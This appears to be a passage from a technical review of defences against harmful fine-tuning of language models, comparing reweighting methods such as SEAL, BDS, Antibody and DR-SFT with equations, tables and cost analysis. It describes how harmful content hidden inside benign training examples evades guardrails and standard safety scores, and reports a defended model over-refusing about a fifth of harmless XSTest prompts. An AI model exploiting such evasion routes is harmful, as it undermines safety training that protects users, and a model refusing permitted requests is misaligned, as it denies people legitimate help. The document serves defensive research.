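Qi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo became more harmful after fine-tuning on Alpaca, which isn't a harmful dataset. In *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem with SAMSum, a collection of dialogues with summaries. They measured the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of harmful test prompts for which a GPT-4 judge rated the model's answer harmful. After plain SFT on SAMSum, ASR was 22.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, 24.8% for Gemma-3-4B-IT and 20.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

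Example weights can do little about such damage if it is spread evenly over the dataset. Write $d_i$ for the amount by which one training step on example $i$ raises the safe loss. To first order, a step on the weighted dataset raises it by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, d_i \;\ge\; \min_i d_i, \qquad \text{if } \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i = 1.$$

The total damage is a weighted average, so if every example does the same small amount of damage, no choice of weights changes the total. Weights can help if some benign examples do more damage than others. Hu and colleagues cite work that found such differences and showed that the most damaging benign examples lie close to harmful ones in the model's representations and gradients. But a method that uses only the loss would miss these examples unless their losses were also high.

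Shen and colleagues tested SEAL on benign data in the OpenOrca experiment described earlier. SEAL gained an average of 1.48 win-rate points over plain SFT across the two safety tests and a test of ordinary instructions. Random selection gained 0.8, and DSIR lost 0.17. SEAL's lead over random selection is small enough to be due to chance, and Shen and colleagues call the improvement slight.

The safe set, a cleaned version of Alpaca, may have contributed to this result. The selector learned to prefer examples that agree with ordinary instruction data, and this preference may do nothing to preserve refusals.

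Hu and colleagues also claim that BDS withstands attacks using benign data, because its HS stayed low on SST2 without harmful examples. But plain SFT did almost as well on the same data, so there was little damage to prevent. A test on Alpaca or SAMSum would show whether BDS can handle benign data that do weaken refusals.

### Harm inside a useful example

A single example can teach the user's task and harmful behaviour at the same time. One weight multiplies the loss on both parts, so it can't reduce the harmful part without reducing the useful part by the same proportion.

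The weight may not fall at all. If a share $f$ of the response tokens is harmful, the example's average loss is

$$\ell = (1-f)\,\ell_{\text{useful}} + f\,\ell_{\text{harmful}}.$$

If the loss is 0.4 on the useful part and 3.0 on the harmful part, and $f = 0.1$, the average loss is 0.66. A benign example of moderate difficulty could have the same loss.

Filtering has trouble with such data too. An and colleagues found that guardrail models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, miss more harmful examples when harmful and harmless content appear together. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) found the same.

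The usual safety scores can also miss the damage. In one group of experiments by An and colleagues, the models almost never answered harmful requests sent alone, with an ASR of at most 1.8 after plain SFT. When the request was combined with a question from the user's task, ASR was between 71 and 91. HS, as the reweighting studies compute it, uses only standalone requests, so it would have made these models look safe.

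An and colleagues didn't test SEAL or BDS on mixed examples, so nobody knows how badly the two methods would do. BDS's training on refusals could still help, but Lisa also keeps training on refusals and provided only partial protection.

### Weights for parts of a response

An obvious remedy is to give each token its own weight. To find which tokens make a model less safe, Li and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model's predictions at each position in the training responses with those of the original safe model and those of a model trained on harmful data. The fine-tuned model's predictions shifted most towards the harmful model's in the first few tokens, where compliant openings replaced refusals such as "I cannot assist you".

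They then excluded the first five tokens of every response from the loss. The resulting model was safer on HEx-PHI than one trained with plain SFT but worse at ordinary instructions, because the opening words of benign answers also help the model learn the task. They also found shifts at later positions, some on words that look harmless. Their method therefore scores every token with two reference models instead of relying on its position.

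The provider has to choose what share of the tokens to discard, much as it has to choose SEAL's cutoff. A variant called TOSS-Pro repeatedly retrains the harmful reference model on examples selected by their scores, which makes the model better at recognising unsafe tokens. Li and colleagues report better safety and task performance than with a method that selects whole examples.

*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* uses a guardrail model to set soft weights. It divides each response into chunks and has the guardrail assess the request together with the response up to the end of chunk $k$. If $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the guardrail's raw scores for the labels "safe" and "unsafe", the weight is

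$$s_k = \frac{e^{a_k}}{e^{a_k} + e^{b_k}},$$

and the loss on the response is

$$\sum_k \sum_{t \in \text{chunk } k} \Big[s_k\,\ell_t(\theta) + (1-s_k)\,\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}_t\Big].$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the loss on token $t$, and $\mathrm{KL}_t$ measures how far the model's prediction has moved from that of the original safety-trained model. In a safe chunk, the model learns the response as in plain SFT. In an unsafe chunk, the second term keeps the model close to its original behaviour. The weight doesn't depend on how easily the model fits the text, so predictable harmful content can still get a low weight. Harmless text later in the response can't raise the weight of an earlier chunk, because the guardrail scores that chunk before receiving the later text.

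In the paper's tests, the average score stayed near zero throughout the harmful responses from Qi and colleagues' attack, and near one on GSM8K. The paper reports a 20.41% improvement over the best earlier defence, without using a safe set. It also proves an upper limit on how much fine-tuning can increase the model's harmfulness. This limit depends on the length of the chunks and the guardrail's error rate, so a less accurate guardrail gives weaker protection.

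### Dual-Reference SFT

An and colleagues developed Dual-Reference SFT (DR-SFT) specifically for harmful content inside benign examples. It compares two fixed models: the original safety-trained model (the positive reference) and a copy fine-tuned for one pass on 2,500 harmful answers from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset (the negative reference).

Write $p_t$ and $n_t$ for the probabilities that the positive and negative references give to training token $t$, and $\pi_t$ for its probability under the model being fine-tuned. DR-SFT calculates a control value

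$$\eta_t = 1 - 4\min\left\{\frac{p_t}{p_t+n_t},\ \frac{1}{2}\right\}$$

and minimises

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_t \log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_t}{p_t} - \eta_t \log\frac{\pi_t}{n_t}\right]\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The form comes from direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model to prefer one answer over another. The gradient for each token is the ordinary SFT gradient multiplied by

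$$(1-\eta_t)\,\sigma\left(\beta\left[\eta_t\log\frac{\pi_t}{n_t} - \log\frac{\pi_t}{p_t}\right]\right).$$

An and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001. The argument of the sigmoid is then close to zero for realistic probabilities, so the sigmoid is about one half and the multiplier becomes

$$w_t \approx \frac{1-\eta_t}{2} = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{2p_t}{p_t+n_t}\right\}.$$

At this setting, DR-SFT is practically plain SFT with a fixed weight for each token. A token keeps its full weight if it is at least as probable under the original model as under the harmful model. The weight falls to 0.67 if the token is half as probable under the original model, 0.18 if it is a tenth as probable, and 0.02 if it is a hundredth as probable. An ablation fits this interpretation, since raising $\beta$ a hundredfold changed ASR on BeaverTails only from 14.3 to 13.4.

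These weights can avoid both errors of the loss-based rules. An unusual word in a benign answer keeps its weight because it is improbable under both references. A harmful word that the model predicts easily can still lose weight, because only the ratio of its probabilities under the two references matters. The weights also don't depend on the other examples in the dataset.

The next table shows the ASR after fine-tuning on data in which every example contained some harmful content, a deliberately severe test. Constrained SFT is an earlier method that limits how far fine-tuning can raise the probability of each training token, most strictly near the start of the response.

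| Model | User's task | Source of harmful content | Plain SFT | Lisa | Constrained SFT | DR-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GSM8K | Qi et al. | 42.2 | 22.7 | 20.3 | 1.3 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GSM8K | BeaverTails | 37.7 | 23.4 | 22.1 | 2.9 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | SAMSum | Qi et al. | 77.2 | 65.5 | 74.7 | 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GSM8K | Qi et al. | 81.2 | 57.7 | 51.8 | 33.3 |
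| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GSM8K | BeaverTails | 54.5 | 41.4 | 48.7 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | SAMSum | Qi et al. | 83.3 | 62.7 | 74.1 | 40.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | GSM8K | Qi et al. | 91.5 | 72.8 | 51.8 | 42.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | GSM8K | BeaverTails | 59.7 | 52.1 | 50.7 | 19.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | SAMSum | Qi et al. | 90.0 | 82.4 | 82.7 | 75.4 |

DR-SFT had the lowest ASR in all nine settings but nearly preserved refusals in only two. In the other seven, ASR was between 19 and 75. DR-SFT also did best when harmful content was rare, but it was still far from perfect. When 5% of the GSM8K examples contained harmful content, it lowered Qwen's ASR from 51.5 to 29.6. When 1% did, it lowered ASR from 31.8 to 16.3. In the experiments where standalone requests revealed almost nothing, ASR was still between 20 and 49 for harmful requests that came with a question from the user's task.

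The method works much better when the harmful examples are separate. When Qwen was fine-tuned only on Qi and colleagues' harmful examples, its ASR was 1.8 with DR-SFT and 95.1 with plain SFT. A plot of $\eta_t$ shows that DR-SFT mainly suppresses the first tokens of a harmful answer, which may explain why mixed examples are harder. After those tokens, the original model can often predict the next word about as well as the harmful model, so later tokens keep most of their weight. The opening of a harmful passage may also stand out less when it follows other text.

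DR-SFT also helped when the data was purely benign, though it helped Llama most. When the models were fine-tuned on SAMSum, it lowered ASR from 22.1 to 2.1 for Llama, from 24.8 to 13.6 for Gemma and from 20.5 to 14.2 for Qwen.

The weights depend on what the negative reference has learned. Training it on 500 harmful examples instead of 2,500 raised Llama's ASR after fine-tuning on BeaverTails only from 14.3 to 15.1, but training it on 250 raised ASR to 19.8. An and colleagues warn that the two references may not differ enough on kinds of harm missing from this training set. They note that if the references were identical, DR-SFT would become Constrained SFT. With $\beta$ at 0.001, the constraint would be so weak that this would be practically plain SFT. DR-SFT therefore needs a harmful set that covers the relevant kinds of harm, instead of a safe set that covers them.

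*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) describes a defence that does not require finding the harmful parts of the training data. It selects tokens from the model's vocabulary that matter for safe behaviour and gives each one a safety weight. During fine-tuning, a penalty keeps the probabilities of these tokens close to a reference model's at every position in the answer, most strictly for the tokens with the highest weights. The other tokens remain almost unconstrained, so the model can learn the user's task. Because the penalty applies whether or not an example is harmful, it could also limit the damage from benign data, provided the selected tokens capture what the model needs to refuse.

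## What does reweighting cost in computation, task performance and data?

A provider doesn't know which uploads contain harmful examples, so it has to apply a reweighting method to every dataset. This mostly affects users with harmless data, whose training takes longer and whose models may perform worse.

### Training a selector first

SEAL takes the most computation to run. On four graphics processors (GPUs), Shen and colleagues needed 16 hours to fine-tune Merlinite-7B on all 112,000 examples in the ordinary way. Training the selector took 14 hours with Pythia-2.8B and 20 hours with Phi-3-mini. Both are much smaller than Merlinite-7B, but each step of selector training processes safe examples as well as user examples. Fine-tuning on the selected 80% then took another 13 hours, so the whole procedure took 27 hours with Pythia and 33 hours with Phi-3-mini. Selector training used 28.3 GB of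 memory per GPU with Pythia and 34.1 GB with Phi-3-mini, modestly more than the 27.9 GB used by ordinary fine-tuning.

Keeping only 20% of the data reduces the total time with Pythia to 17 hours, 14 of which go to training the selector. Fine-tuning on a random 20% takes 3 hours and made Merlinite-7B about as safe. Compared with random selection, the trained selector improved only the result on the user's task, by 1.8 win-rate points.

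Reusing the selector is a better way to recover the time spent training it. At 80%, each run on the selected data takes 3 hours less than a run on the full dataset. A selector trained with Pythia would therefore make up its training time by the fifth run, and one trained with Phi-3-mini by the seventh. Training the selector would also take less time relative to fine-tuning if a small model selected data for a much larger one, though Merlinite-7B is the largest model for which Shen and colleagues report such a transfer.

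These savings help a developer who has one large dataset and several models. Nguyen and colleagues point out that they help a fine-tuning service much less, because its users may upload many different datasets and it trains on each only once. The service would have to train a selector for each upload and then store it or throw it away.

### Weighting during fine-tuning

BDS and Antibody don't require running a selector beforehand. The table gives the published running times, which we can compare only within a row because the datasets and hardware differ between rows.

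| Method | Safety training, once per model | Fine-tuning, per user dataset | Plain SFT on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL, keeping 80% | – | 27 or 33 hours | 16 hours |
| BDS | – | 0.64 hours | 0.61 hours |
| Antibody | 5.81 hours | 0.46 hours | 0.26 hours |

Hu and colleagues count operations to explain why BDS adds little computation. If the model has $f$ parameters, the scheduler has $w$, and training takes $n$ steps, the running time is proportional to $n(f + w)$. With 1,000 user examples, $w$ is 1,000, which is negligible beside the model's billions of parameters. The neural scheduler needs more computation because each example also has to pass through its 125 million parameters.

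This count leaves out the refusals. Each BDS step trains on ten refusals as well as ten user examples, which should take about twice as long as training on the user examples alone. Yet a pass through the data took 2.04 minutes with BDS and 2.01 with ordinary fine-tuning, and memory use differed by only 0.12 GB. Most likely, the baseline processed as many examples per step as BDS did. If so, the comparison measures the time and memory added by the weights but not by the refusals.

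The small difference also suggests that the program skips a forward pass. The printed algorithm needs this pass to calculate each example's loss under the newly updated model, which the scheduler then uses. The program probably reuses the losses it already calculated to update the model.

Hu and colleagues also report that BDS trains more than three times as fast as Booster and needs less than half the memory. Booster's extra time and memory go to its safety training, which computes three gradients per step. The provider runs this training only once per model, so BDS has the advantage only if few users fine-tune each model.

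Antibody adds computation both to the initial safety training and to every fine-tuning run. Its safety training took 5.81 hours, compared with 1.00 for SFT on refusals and 5.09 for Booster. During fine-tuning, it calculates the probability of a refusal for every example at every step, and a run took 77% longer than plain SFT. Memory use rose only from 40.1 to 42.5 GB. Nguyen and colleagues call the extra fine-tuning time marginal in their evaluation, but list it as a particular concern among the method's limitations because it recurs with every request. After about 24 requests, the extra 0.2 hours per run add up to more than the extra safety training time over SFT. If one upload in a thousand contained harmful examples, the provider would use 200 additional GPU-hours for each harmful upload.

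### Accuracy on the user's task

FA went up in most tests, although a defence that holds back part of the training data might be expected to lower accuracy. The next table compares the methods on Llama2-7B. The first three result columns come from Hu and colleagues, at a harmful ratio of 0.10, and the last three from Nguyen and colleagues, at 0.20.

| Task | Plain SFT | Booster | BDS | Plain SFT | Booster | Antibody |
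|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 93.1 | 93.2 | 93.7 | 92.7 | 92.6 | 93.6 |
| AGNEWS | 85.9 | 87.2 | 89.1 | 85.4 | 86.7 | 87.3 |
| GSM8K | 15.2 | 17.1 | 18.3 | 10.9 | 16.3 | 15.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 45.7 | 45.2 | 48.1 | 61.4 | 65.2 | 58.1 |

Much of the apparent gain comes from how the researchers define the plain SFT baseline. In both studies, it consists of SFT on refusals followed by SFT on the user's data. Nguyen and colleagues trained for 20 passes on about 5,000 refusals with a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-4}$, then fine-tuned with a rate 50 times lower. The first stage can make a model refuse so often that the smaller updates in the second don't fully teach it the task. A method that avoids this problem will beat the baseline on FA even if its data weights contribute nothing.

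On SST2, BDS had an average FA 3.4 points above that of plain SFT across harmful ratios from 0 to 0.20. More than two thirds of this lead came from the run without harmful data, where BDS scored 93.8 and plain SFT 81.5. At the other ratios the lead was between 0.6 and 2.3 points.

Hu and colleagues attribute the low score to a loss of plasticity, or ability to learn, in the safety-trained model. In their account, harmful examples restore this ability by acting as counterexamples to the refusals, while BDS avoids the problem by training on both kinds of data together. Harmful data did not help on GSM8K, where the FA of plain SFT fell from 12.2 without harmful data to 10.5 at a harmful ratio of 0.25, probably because harmful examples replaced mathematics problems in a dataset of fixed size.

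Removing parts of a defence gives a fairer estimate of how much they reduce task accuracy. On SST2 at a harmful ratio of 0.30, removing the weights from BDS raised FA from 93.3 to 93.7, a difference of about three of the 872 test sentences. Removing the refusals instead raised FA by about half a point. Both parts therefore reduce accuracy very little on this easy task, and neither explains the gain over plain SFT. The same ablation on GSM8K would be more informative, since accuracy there has more room to change.

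For Antibody, such an ablation on GSM8K exists:

| Version | FA (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 10.90 |
| With the flatness term in safety training | 16.00 |
| With example weights as well | 13.83 |
| With the refusal term as well (full Antibody) | 15.07 |

The gain comes from safety training. Adding the weights lowered accuracy by 2.2 points, and the refusal term recovered about half of that drop. Booster, which has similar safety training but no weights, also scored higher than the full method. The weights may lower accuracy because they concentrate on a few examples in each batch, so the model learns less from the others.

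Antibody scored 3.3 points lower than plain SFT on AlpacaEval, but chance could easily produce such a gap. The score comes from one training run and 105 prompts, so the gap amounts to three or four answers. Antibody's gain on GSM8K is more reliable because it comes from 1,000 questions and three runs, and a similar gain appeared at every harmful ratio tested.

SEAL has a small effect on the user's task. On test questions from SlimOrca, its win rate against plain SFT was 53.9% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 55.8% for Merlinite-7B. Random selection reached 50.8% and 55.0%, so for Merlinite-7B nearly all of the gain came from training on less data. When the whole user dataset was benign, SEAL's win rate was 49.8%, a slight loss that Shen and colleagues attribute to the removal of good examples.

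### Refusals of harmless requests

FA doesn't measure whether a model has become too cautious outside the user's task. A model can label film reviews correctly and still refuse a harmless question about medicine or crime. Hu and colleagues checked for this with the safe prompts in XSTest. GPT-4 judged that the BDS model fully answered 76.4% of them, refused 21.2% and partly refused 2.4%. In one case, the model refused to explain the best way to poison someone in the video game *The Witcher 3*.

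Hu and colleagues describe these as a few refusals and attribute them to the base model's limited understanding of language. But a refusal rate above one in five is high for an assistant, and they report no XSTest result for an undefended model. Training on refusals is an equally plausible cause. The weights could add to the problem if the scheduler also lowers the influence of harmless open-ended answers, which teach the model to be helpful. Running XSTest on models trained with plain SFT and with the unweighted mixture would separate these explanations.

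Nguyen and colleagues evaluate Antibody only on harmful score (HS) and fine-tuning accuracy (FA). Antibody's safety training includes an extra loss on stock refusals, so it would be particularly useful to test whether the model also refuses harmless requests, using a benchmark like XSTest.

### How much trusted data each method needs

BDS needed the least safe data in tests. When Hu and colleagues gave it only 100 refusals, its HS was 1.7 and its FA was 93.6. Booster's HS was 62.2 with a safe set of the same size, probably because it uses its refusals only before fine-tuning.

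These refusals come from BeaverTails, which covers 14 categories of harm, so a random sample of 100 would contain about seven per category. A provider whose policy covers other kinds of harm would also need examples of those. Datasets with more harmful examples may need a larger safe set; the test with entirely harmful data used 5,000 refusals.

Antibody is more sensitive to the amount of data. Nguyen and colleagues varied the size of its safety-training set and averaged HS over SST2, AGNEWS and GSM8K:

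| Refusals | Booster, HS (%) | Antibody, HS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 39.3 | 6.4 |
| 2,500 | 25.0 | 3.5 |
| 4,972 | 13.1 | 1.3 |

Antibody also needs an equal number of harmful answers. Hu and colleagues argue that such a set is hard to build because the provider can't know what future attackers will upload. But a safe set can also lack refusals for new kinds of harm.

SEAL needs no harmful examples, and the ordinary instruction data in its safe set are easy to obtain in bulk. But Shen and colleagues used as many safe examples as user examples in both the main experiments and the benign experiment. Safety Optimal Transport needs only 50 trusted examples of the user's task, but it also needs thousands of harmful examples.

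### Who can use these methods

Only the party that runs the training can apply example weights, but the user doesn't have to cooperate or even know about the defence. If the provider hosts the fine-tuned model, the user can only train it further through that provider. A user who gets the parameters can run plain SFT again, and the example weights leave nothing in the model to prevent this, so for open models weighting can only help people who want a safe result. Antibody's safety training does remain in the parameters, but the ablation with its flatness term suggests that it protects a model much less when plain SFT follows.

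Providers may also offer forms of training that these methods don't yet cover, such as direct preference optimisation and reinforcement fine-tuning, which Nguyen and colleagues name as future work. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model generates its own answers and a reward determines which ones it learns from. The reward could favour harmful answers even if the user's dataset contains no harmful responses to downweight.

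Users of a hosted service must also trust the provider. Hu and colleagues warn that someone could use the same technique to amplify an ideology by giving more weight to examples that support it. A user who sees only the finished model would struggle to detect this, or to notice that a legitimate but unusual part of the dataset had received almost no weight. A provider could address the second problem by returning each example's final weight along with the model, so that users can see which examples received little weight.
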